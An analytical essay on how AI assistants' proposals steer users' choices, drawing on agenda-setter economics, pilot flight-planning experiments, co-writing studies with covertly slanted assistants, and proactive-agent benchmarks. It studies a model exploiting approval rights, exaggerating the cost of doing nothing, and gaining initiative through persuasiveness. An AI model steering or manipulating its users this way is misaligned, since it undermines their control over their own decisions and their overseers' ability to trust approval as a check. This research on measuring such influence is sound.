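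Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents separately on autonomy, effect on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. Like Feng and colleagues' scale, it concerns how an agent pursues a goal, not where the goal came from.

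Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address goal-setting elsewhere in their scheme. At GC.5, the top of their scale for goal complexity, an agent can "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way and interpret underspecified objectives". They also remark that more general agents can set their own objectives. They therefore treat originating goals as a mark of the most advanced agents.

That seems wrong for chat assistants. The charity's assistant interpreted an underspecified objective when it narrowed the manager's complaint to winning back former donors, and so gave the manager a goal. Ordinary chatbots do this every day, including ChatGPT-3.5, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate at GC.3, so a system doesn't need to be very advanced to meet half of the description of GC.5.

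These scales rate what a system can do or how its designers have limited it, but not who set the goal in a particular exchange. Anyone rating an assistant should therefore record the level at which it acts and, separately, whether it may introduce its own goals and options.

### What an approver controls

Economists worked out in the 1970s how much control a right of refusal provides. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, consider a body such as a school board that proposes a budget to local voters, who can accept or reject it but can't amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback, usually set by law, such as last year's figure or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the setter, because it sets the agenda, and assume it wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

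The arithmetic is simple for one user and one model. Suppose the decision is how many emails to send each former donor per year. The manager's ideal is 4, doing nothing means 0, and the manager's loss is the distance from the ideal:

loss = |number of emails − 4|

Doing nothing gives a loss of 4, so the manager will accept anything from 0 to 8. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that someone who is indifferent says yes. If the model favors 7, perhaps because its developer judged it by how much money its appeals raised within a year, it proposes 7. The manager approves, because a loss of 3 is better than a loss of 4.

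The model gets what it favors, even though the manager could have refused. If it favored 10, the most it could get approved would be 8, and the manager would be no better off than with no emails. So approval protects the user from plans worse than doing nothing, but it lets through any plan that is better, however far it is from what the user would have chosen.

The result changes if the manager can make a plan too. Suppose the manager could work out the ideal plan alone in an afternoon, and that work counts as a loss of 1. The manager will then accept only 3 to 5 emails, so the model does best by proposing 5. More generally, if the manager's own planning counts as a loss of c, the model gets 4 + c or 7, whichever is smaller. It gets 6 when c is 2, and once c reaches 3 the manager's ability to plan makes no difference.

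The manager never makes a plan in this example, but being able to make one is enough to change what the model proposes. Whether the model proposes 5 or 7, the transcript shows the manager saying "go ahead", and a coder would credit the model with the number. An interface that lets users edit a plan directly, as at Feng and colleagues' level 2, can have a similar effect by making it easier to change a 7 to a 4.

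The same example shows why the lower half of the ten-level scale matters. At level 2, the model offers a complete set of options, and the manager picks 4. At level 4, it offers a single suggestion, and the manager ends up with 7. The outcome is also 7 at level 5, where the model sends the emails on approval, and at level 7, where it sends them without asking. At level 3, the outcome depends on which options the model includes. If they are 7, 8 and 9, the manager compares all three, freely chooses the best, and still gets 7.

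Romer and Rosenthal find that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the setter gains from making the proposal. Their example is Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which was based on the district's 1916 spending plus 6% a year. The theory predicts that, among otherwise similar districts, those with the lowest limits would approve the largest budgets, because voting no would leave their schools with the least money.

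Unlike Oregon's school boards, which could not change the fallback, a language model can at least change what the user believes about it. If it persuades the manager that doing nothing would be as bad as missing the ideal by 6, the manager will accept anything up to 10. A coder should therefore record a model's warnings about the consequences of doing nothing as part of its proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal also reach a result they admit is paradoxical. Voters can be better off if the setter is allowed to impose some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback. The charity could do the same with a standing arrangement to send each former donor two emails a year. The manager would then accept only 2 to 6 emails, so the model would get approval for 6 instead of 7. In this case, the manager gets a better plan overall by giving up approval over a small part of it.

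### Formal and real authority

In the setter model, the user knows the ideal plan, but the charity manager asked because they didn't know it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) covers this situation. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss who hasn't studied the options will often approve a subordinate's recommendation, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the subordinate wants roughly what the boss wants.

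In their model, the boss finds out which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. A boss who knows the answer picks their own favorite, and one who doesn't know takes the subordinate's recommendation if there is one. The probability that the subordinate has real authority is therefore:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the manager looks into the options properly one time in five, and the model comes up with a worthwhile plan nine times in ten. The manager has formal authority in every case but makes the real decision in 20% of them. The model makes it in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and nothing happens in the other 8%.

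How closely the boss looks depends on what looking is worth. Say the boss's favorite project is worth B to the boss and the subordinate's favorite is worth αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. The benefit to the boss of finding out personally is then:

B × (1 − αe)

If α and e are both 0.5, this comes to 0.75B, which justifies some effort. If they are both 0.9, it is only 0.19B. The manager therefore has less reason to check proposals from a better assistant.

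This makes approval rates hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues worry about users who stop paying attention and approve whatever a level 4 agent proposes. They also worry that an agent with its own aims could gradually get such users to approve riskier proposals. But a sensible manager with an excellent assistant would also approve nearly everything. A 98% approval rate could come from either kind of user, and the two can be told apart only when the assistant proposes something bad.

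Aghion and Tirole also studied how the boss's checking affects the subordinate, who has less reason to investigate projects if the boss often overrules the results. Being overruled presumably doesn't reduce a language model's effort, but using AI may reduce a human employee's. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans apply the theory to an organization that must give a decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choice may suit the organization better, but the employee then has less reason to learn about the options. Athey and colleagues show that an organization that values this effort is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

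At the charity, the trustees must decide how much to leave to the assistant. If it settles every appeal, the manager has little reason to get to know the donors. After a few years, the effort the manager needs to work out a good plan alone might rise from 1 to 3. In the setter model, that is enough to move the outcome from 5 to 7, even though the manager's right to approve has not changed.

### Where these models fit badly

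The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's theory is someone like a school superintendent, who wants a larger budget and may sincerely believe that the schools need it. Rosenthal (2012) later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the theory "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Predicting an outcome requires knowing what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, how the voters behave and what everyone knows.

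When the setter is a language model, its preference is the hardest of these to specify. The model might recommend emails today and a fundraising event tomorrow, or change its recommendation when the manager rewords the question. It may have nothing that corresponds to wanting 7. Training could still make its proposals lean consistently in one direction, which would have much the same effect as an aim, but nobody should assume such a lean without testing for it.

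Approval is fairly weak protection even if the model has no aim at all. Suppose its proposals are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8 emails, allowing fractions for simplicity. The manager approves them all because none is worse than doing nothing, and the average loss is 2. A manager who could make the ideal plan at a loss of 1 would accept only the quarter of proposals between 3 and 5, and plan alone the rest of the time. The average loss would then be 0.875.

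Romer and Rosenthal's voters also vote only once, on a single proposal, whereas a chatbot's user can ask for another with almost no effort. If each new proposal is an independent draw from the same range, and the manager picks the best of n, the average loss is 4/(n + 1), which falls from 2 with one proposal to 1 with three and 0.4 with nine. On these assumptions, asking for three options is about as good as being able to make a plan for a cost of 1.

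The proposals may not be independent, however. Three versions of the same email campaign are closer to one draw than to three, and a model that tends towards 7 will keep doing so however often the manager asks. The manager also has to recognize the better option when it appears. One experiment used flight planning to test how readily people look past a machine's recommendation.

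## How to test whether a proposal changed the user's choice

The charity manager might have emailed former donors even if the model had never mentioned them, and we can't tell from the transcript. Researchers can't rerun that conversation, but they can run an experiment that compares many people who saw a proposal with similar people who didn't.

### Comparing people with and without the proposal

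Suppose a researcher gives 200 charity managers the same account of falling donations. The researcher randomly selects 100 of them to see a recommendation to email former donors, and the other 100 decide without one. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between their choices is probably due to the recommendation.

Say 65 managers choose the emails after seeing the recommendation, against 30 in the other group. The recommendation has raised the share by 35 percentage points. At most about 30 of the 65 would have chosen the emails anyway, because that is how many did so unprompted. The recommendation therefore made the difference for at least 35 of the 65, or 54%. If p₁ is the share who choose the emails with the recommendation and p₀ the share who choose them without it:

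smallest share of choices due to the proposal = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The true share is higher if the recommendation also discouraged some managers from choosing the emails. Nobody can tell which 35 managers changed their choice. But someone judging a real case like the charity's could start from 54% as a rough minimum for the chance that the model's recommendation changed the manager's choice, provided the manager resembles the people in the experiment.

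The researcher can also vary when the proposal appears, showing it to some managers at once and to others only after they have written down their own ideas. Or the researcher can vary what the model recommends, such as emails for one group and a fundraising event for another. Both groups then get the same amount of help, so any difference in their choices comes from what the model recommends and not from the convenience of having a recommendation. Other researchers have used this kind of design to test whether advice makes people less honest.

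A good test measures more than the final choice, because two managers can both pick the emails, one after working through four alternatives and the other after ten seconds. It also records which alternatives people explored, their attitudes some time after the task, and how much control they felt they had.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment of this kind with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. They all worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

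Layton and colleagues built three versions of a flight-planning tool and randomly assigned ten pilots to each. All three versions showed the weather on a map, along with the fuel, time and distance for up to four routes, and every pilot had access to the same weather data. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route point by point and the computer filled in details such as fuel use. In the second version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all these features and also opened each case with a suggested route the pilot had not requested.

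The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route or direction that the automatic version suggested, and how many worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

| Case | Automatic suggestion | Chose it: sketching | Chose it: on request | Chose it: automatic | Explored more than one direction (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
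| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North, close to the storm; reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North; clearly better | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8, 5, 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms; poor | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5, 3, 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North; debatable | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6, 5, 9 |

In case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who sketched their own route kept further from it. Layton and colleagues traced this to a single point on the map, where a pilot drawing the route had to choose between turning towards the destination and staying north for another leg. To choose, the pilot had to zoom in, and the close-up showed that the turn passed near the storm, which led pilots to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at the whole route on a national map and decided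 it was fine.

Both routes were reasonable, but the pilots who drew the route had considered a risk that most of the others hadn't, although everyone had access to the data. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make people think less about uncertainty, yet they admit that they overlooked the uncertainty in case 1 much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

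### A bad suggestion in case 3

Layton and colleagues picked case 3 because the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some rose to 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two large storms that could have grown and merged. The computer didn't allow for this because it treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, though it had some moderate turbulence near the end.

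Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with three in the group that could request suggestions and one in the group that could only sketch. In another report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. By the formula above, the design changed the choice of at least three of the four.

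The fourfold difference rests on only five pilots, four in one group and one in the other. If five of the 20 pilots in these two groups were going to fly east whichever version they used, random assignment would still split them at least as unevenly as four to one about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues report significance tests for the route differences in cases 1 and 2, but not for this one. They would have needed about 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of confirming a real difference between 10% and 40%.

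The count also can't show whether it matters who starts, the pilot or the computer. Three pilots took the bad route when they could ask the computer for suggestions, and four took it when the computer suggested it without being asked.

### Why "overreliance" is too shallow

In case 3, the pilots in the automatic group explored the most, but they also chose the poor route most often. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch. This doesn't fit well with the natural explanation that the pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking.

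One pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's eastern route with the original plan, then sketched a western route of his own. He saw that it had moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight, rejected it, and flew east. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer to go west.

Several others in the group did the same. They rejected the western route for a single fault, saw no other plausible alternative, and went back to the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of considering whether the storms on either side of the eastern route might move. Layton and colleagues therefore call labels like "overreliance" too shallow to guide tool design, because they don't explain what the pilots failed to consider or why.

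Their objection is right, but the broader term "automation bias" still fits in one sense, because these pilots accepted a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. They checked a lot, but mostly the alternative. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the computer's proposal had become the fallback, and the pilot's own idea had to beat it.

Suppose the charity manager asks about grants, hears that they take six months, and returns to the emails. Someone reading the AI model's logs would see that the manager considered an alternative, but would find no evidence that the manager ever asked what might go wrong with the emails.

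Drawing the route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. One pilot with the sketching version chose the same poor eastern route on his own, because he chose each leg separately and never compared east with west as a whole. Like the pilot in the automatic group, he said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another drew a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

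### When the pilots did worse alone

Case 2 supports the opposite conclusion. A line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Oakland to Joliet, and the smaller storm to the south made a southern detour look attractive, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. No pilots in the automatic group went south, and the difference between the three groups was statistically significant.

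Three of the pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind display. The pilots who could request suggestions looked at it even less. Only three of the ten did, yet nine of the ten went north. The computer had already included the wind in its fuel and time estimates, so they could do well without knowing why north was better. That is a benefit of a good proposal, but it also means that a good outcome doesn't show that the person understood the plan.

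More exploration didn't help much here either. Eight of the ten sketchers worked out routes on both sides of the storm, twice as many as in the automatic group, and they still made the worse choices.

Case 4 had no agreed right answer. Going north of a storm near Dallas saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north, and pilots usually prefer to pass upwind. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be chance. Even if it were real, we would have to decide how much risk the savings justify before calling it a harm or a benefit.

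*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up report with almost the same title as the study of pilots, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) considered the dispatchers and pilots together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's thinking can significantly affect how the person sizes up the situation and judges the alternatives.

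The effect of offering a route early is hard to establish because the automatic version differed from the other two both in offering a route at the start and in offering it unasked. No group received an unrequested suggestion after thinking for a while. To isolate timing, a researcher would have to show everyone the same unrequested route, some at the start and others ten minutes in.

### Suggestions about what to write

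Language models let researchers run much larger experiments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third, chosen at random, wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of them, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad.

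A separate group of 500 people then judged the sentences. Writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Part of this difference is the assistant's own text, because writers accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote about another quarter jointly with it. The survey afterwards is better evidence that people's views changed, since they answered it without suggestions. Among those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. By the earlier formula, the assistant accounts for at least 22% of the favorable answers in its group. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

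Laziness explains only part of the effect on the essays. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's view. Those who spent four to six minutes moved about half as far, which was still significant.

Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for people's opinions before the writing task, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked at the end what each person had thought beforehand, but the assistant had apparently influenced those recollections too. With random assignment, researchers can measure the average effect without asking beforehand, because the control group shows what people would have said without suggestions. They need the recollections only to find out whose views the assistant matched or opposed.

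### Reactive writing

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how suggestions get into people's essays. In the study, 19 new participants wrote with a similar slanted assistant. Right afterwards, the researchers replayed each session to the writer, pausing when a suggestion appeared and asking what the writer had been thinking.

Many writers said that when they stopped to think, a suggestion appeared and they started reading it instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often accepted it if it didn't contradict what they meant to say. Finally, they added a personal example or changed the wording, but usually kept the suggested idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because the writer begins by judging somebody else's idea instead of searching for one.

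Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. One writer who disliked social media kept getting suggestions that favored it and started arguing against them, so the suggestions still determined the subject. Similarly, the charity manager could turn down the emails but spend the rest of the conversation explaining why the charity shouldn't contact former donors, and never discuss its costs.

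Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the writing and suggestions into 20 topics, such as loneliness, misinformation and keeping in touch with family. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for almost two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. Writers evidently spent much of the time they saved by accepting suggestions on reading and judging them.

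The main result is that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. The odds ratio was 1.65 for text that people wrote themselves rather than accepted from the assistant.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of writers who see no suggestion about misinformation mention it. Their odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 0.99, or a chance of 50%, which is two and a half times the starting chance, not four times. For self-written text, if the starting chance is also 20%, the odds rise to 0.41 and the chance to 29%. When a topic is already common, the chance grows by a smaller multiple, so the same 3.97 would raise a 50% chance to 80%.

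In case 3, the pilots' odds of taking the bad route were 4/6 in the automatic group and 1/9 in the sketching group. The odds ratio was therefore 6, although only four times as many pilots took the bad route in the automatic group. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which kind of ratio each one reports.

The figure of 3.97 probably overstates the suggestions' effect. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone already writing about loneliness was more likely to get suggestions about loneliness. Some of the association therefore comes from the writer's influence on the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal" and recommend experiments that test causation directly.

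Comparing the groups avoids most of this problem because people were assigned to them at random. Writers with the critical assistant still gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone did, and those with the favorable assistant gave more to global connections. The assistants therefore influenced what people wrote about, although nobody can tell from these data exactly how much a single suggestion adds.

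### Feeling in control

The writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues mostly felt in full control. One acknowledged drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with that, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Another said the assistant had no influence, because they had turned down some of its suggestions.

The larger experiment had similar results. Only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those with opposing views, 30% noticed, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

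These writers were right that they had control. They could delete any word, and about a quarter of those in the 2023 experiment accepted no suggestions. But they mistakenly took this control as evidence that the assistant hadn't influenced them. As Bhat and colleagues point out, writers could choose whether to accept an idea but not which ideas the assistant showed them. People seem to feel in control when they can refuse suggestions, and the charity manager could also refuse throughout.

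People also have trouble noticing the influence, since each of them writes only one essay and can't compare it with one written without the suggestion. One participant did say that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind unaided, but that was after watching a replay. A company that wants to know whether its assistant steers users therefore needs a comparison group and should not rely on asking users whether they felt free to choose.

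A few writers did not feel in control. One trained writer found the suggestions so intrusive that they tried to type too fast for any to appear. Such irritation may offer some protection, but designers should not aim to cause it.

### From slanted essays to ordinary plans

Both writing studies used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. When Jakesch and colleagues put their hidden instruction only at the start, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. They had to insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the assistant arguing for the intended side. An ordinary assistant may therefore push less consistently in one direction and more often reinforce what the user already thinks. It still influences which topics come up, because it has to raise some points and leave out others.

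It's unclear how well the results carry over to newer models. A more capable model might persuade more people with better arguments, but its developers might also have trained it to present several sides. The form of the help matters too. GPT-3's suggestions appeared in the middle of people's sentences within a couple of seconds of a pause, whereas the charity manager asked a question and could take all day to consider the answer. Bhat and colleagues expect that their setup may exaggerate the effect compared with less intrusive tools, such as chat-based planning.

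The essays were also about a question on which reasonable people disagree, so a change in what people wrote was neither better nor worse in itself. With plans, the quality of the outcome matters as much as whether the proposal influenced the user. A test should therefore include good, bad and debatable proposals, as the flight-planning study did. Layton and colleagues' automatic version would have looked like a clear improvement if they had run only case 2, and like a hazard if they had run only case 3.

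Their counts can at least illustrate how to weigh the two. In case 2, the automatic version reduced bad choices from four in ten to none. In case 3, it increased them from one in ten to four. Suppose a fraction g of its suggestions are good. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the version breaks even when:

0.4g = 0.3(1 − g)

That gives a g of about 43%, so the computer could be wrong more often than right and still be worth having. But the mistakes in case 3 were more serious. Pilots who erred there chose to fly between two severe storms, while those who erred in case 2 lost eight minutes. If flying between the storms is ten times as bad as losing eight minutes, the computer has to be right about 88% of the time to be worth having.

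## How to decide when an assistant should make a proposal

The automatic version of the flight-planning tool opened every case with a route, whether or not the pilot needed one. An assistant could instead decide in each situation whether a proposal is likely to help, and make one only if it is. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for making this decision, and researchers who study proactive assistants still build on it.

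### Act, ask or stay silent

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, demonstrated the rule with LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then stayed silent, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

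The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence in the message, then for each option:

expected utility = p × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

Suppose a colleague's message suggests lunch next week, and the outcomes have the following values on a scale from 0 to 1.

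| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, at p ≈ 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, at p ≈ 0.78. LookOut should stay silent below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. At p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.75, silence 0.6 and acting 0.5. If LookOut couldn't ask, there would be a single threshold between silence and acting, at p ≈ 0.56.

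The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is in a hurry, silence might be worth 0 instead of 0.2 to someone who wanted help, and LookOut should start asking at 0.27. Unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut's threshold for acting should then be higher.

LookOut also adjusted when it offered help and how much. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If it couldn't determine which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

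Whoever chooses the values in the table decides how much initiative the assistant takes. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

### A goal that exists before the assistant speaks

Horvitz's rule rests on the unstated assumption that p is the probability of something already true or false about the user before the assistant does anything. That was reasonable for LookOut, because the colleague had already suggested lunch and LookOut only had to work out whether the user wanted to arrange it. It is less reasonable for the charity's assistant, because the manager may not have thought of winning back former donors until the model suggested it.

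Asking users what they want before proposing a plan can still influence their answer. A manager who had never considered emailing former donors might say yes to "Would you like to email your former donors?" because of the question. "What would you like to be different by spring?" suggests much less, so the answer is better evidence of what the manager already wanted.

If a proposal can give the user a new goal, acceptance doesn't show that the assistant guessed right. In the imagined experiment with 200 charity managers, 30% chose the emails unprompted and 65% chose them after a recommendation. An assistant that counted every acceptance as a correct guess would set p at 0.65 instead of about 0.3. With the values in the table, it would then ask when it should stay silent.

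Now suppose the developer makes the recommendation more persuasive and 80% of managers accept it. The assistant's estimate passes 0.78, so it starts sending emails without asking. The assistant has gained the initiative by being persuasive, even though the number of managers who wanted the emails before seeing the recommendation hasn't changed.

LookOut's continued learning carries some of this risk. It stored a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar or scheduling tools within a set time. If it did this even when it had prompted the user, it would have been partly confirming its own predictions. This would matter little for lunch appointments, but it could matter a good deal for an assistant that proposes a charity's plans for the year.

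A goal created by a proposal can be a good one. The manager might never have thought of former donors, accept the proposal, and be glad of it a year later. Horvitz's table has no column for this outcome. The proposal would count as a mistake if judged by what the manager wanted beforehand, and as a correct guess if judged by acceptance. Neither description is accurate. The proposal's value depends on how things turned out compared with what would have happened without it.

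### Testing agents that guess what people want

Recent benchmarks for proactive agents mostly keep Horvitz's premise. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with apps such as email, messaging and shopping. One language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. In their example, the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a roommate texts to say they are out of soap. A proactive assistant would add soap to the list without being asked, although in the benchmark it must first get the user's approval.

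In the formal model behind the benchmark, the user has a set of goals, which they don't state, and takes actions towards them. The assistant watches these actions and any new events, such as incoming messages, and tries to infer the goals. On most turns it should do nothing. When it does propose a plan, the user accepts if they believe it will help with at least one of their goals, and the assistant then carries it out. Two scores measure how well this goes:

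acceptance rate = plans the user accepts / plans the assistant proposes

goal success rate = goals achieved by the end / goals the user has

Until the user accepts a plan, the assistant can only read information. The simulated user has to open apps and move between screens as a person would, while the assistant can use every app directly.

Nathani and colleagues ran seven models through 143 scenarios, four times each. The table gives the results for five of the models, including the proposal rate, the share of turns on which the assistant proposed something.

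| Model | Goal success | Acceptance | Proposal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 67.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 78.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 70.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 63.7% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often as Claude but achieved less. Even Claude was inconsistent, succeeding at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but in all four runs in only 18.2%. Both models are from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

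Acceptance is a poor guide to success even here, where creating goals shouldn't be an issue. The simulated user accepted 63.7% of the proposals from Qwen, a small model, but Qwen often failed to carry them out. Timing also mattered. About three-quarters of Gemma's proposals led the user to look for more information before deciding, often because the assistant had read a whole email when the user had seen only the notification.

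In the formal model, the user's goals are fixed from the start, so acceptance shows that the user already had a goal the plan seemed to serve. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but the benchmark can't detect an assistant that talks people into things. It also gives no credit for achieving a worthwhile goal that the scenario's writers didn't think of. The researchers told the simulated user to be strict and reject vague proposals, and they acknowledge that some real users would accept without checking. The ranking of assistants stayed the same when they changed the model playing the user.

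### Asking now for use later

Under Horvitz's rule, a question's value depends on whether it helps with the task at hand. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, study questions whose answers are useful only after that task is done. In one example, the user dislikes crowded or loud events but has never said so. If the agent doesn't find this out while the user is available, it may later accept an invitation to a crowded event on the user's behalf.

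Their benchmark gives 20 simulated users a total of 284 hidden preferences. Each agent first helps a user with everyday tasks and can ask questions while doing so. Then the user goes offline, and the agent faces tasks in which the right action depends on a hidden preference. Telling an agent the relevant preference raised its accuracy by 62 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Encouraging agents to ask about lasting preferences recovered at most 15.5% of that gap.

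The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent would usually get wrong without knowing the preference. They also fixed each preference in advance, so their tasks don't cover a person who had no view on, say, crowded events until the agent asked. Still, agents that rarely ask people what they want are not in a good position to make proposals on their behalf.

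### Two accounts of proactivity from September 2026

Two papers from September 2026 set out general theories of proactive agents. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipating and filling gaps in what a user needs "without an explicit request". By that definition, the charity's assistant was not proactive, because the manager had asked what to do.

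In *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system acts proactively if it introduces something the user's instruction didn't entail, such as a subgoal, a time to act or a commitment to an outside action, when it could have done otherwise. The charity's assistant did this when it turned a complaint about donations into a campaign to win back former donors. A timer that the user set isn't proactive, even though it starts the interaction. This definition is more useful for working out who decided what, because it depends on what the user specified rather than on who opened the conversation.

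Tang and colleagues also require the system's objective to include a benefit that the user endorses or shares. Their definition excludes an assistant built solely to sell things but includes one built both to help people and to sell things, so the label "proactive" offers little protection against commercial steering.

The two papers disagree about what such an agent should aim for. Oh and colleagues would maximize a weighted sum of three scores, for doing useful work, doing it at the right time, and keeping the user's trust. Tang and colleagues would maximize the benefit to the user minus the harm from interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy, while treating permission as a limit that no benefit can override. They say an agent should interpret trust and acceptance rather than automatically maximize them. That seems safer, since an agent could raise both by being agreeable or persuasive.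 People gave above-average ratings to conversations with Claude that risked distorting their judgment. Oh and colleagues do say that reliance should be appropriate, and one of their trust measures is whether the agent went only as far as the user wanted, which is harder to raise by being agreeable or persuasive.

Tang and colleagues generalize Horvitz's rule in two ways that matter here. First, the probability of a goal is not enough to decide whether to speak. Even if the manager certainly wants an email campaign, a badly written draft could be worse than silence. Second, an assistant that stays silent can still speak later. In the LookOut example, silence was worth only 0.2 to a user who wanted an appointment. If LookOut could raise the matter an hour later with little harm, silence might be worth 0.6, and LookOut should then stay quiet until p reached 0.6 instead of 0.33.

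In a study by Oh and colleagues, thirty students and professionals read scenarios about an agent's behavior and judged whether they would accept its help. They strongly favored waiting. They accepted correct work only 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was doing, but accepted work that needed correcting the next morning 97.8% of the time when the agent did it while the user was away. Most still preferred to wait when looking at the work immediately would have taken ten minutes and interfered with nothing else.

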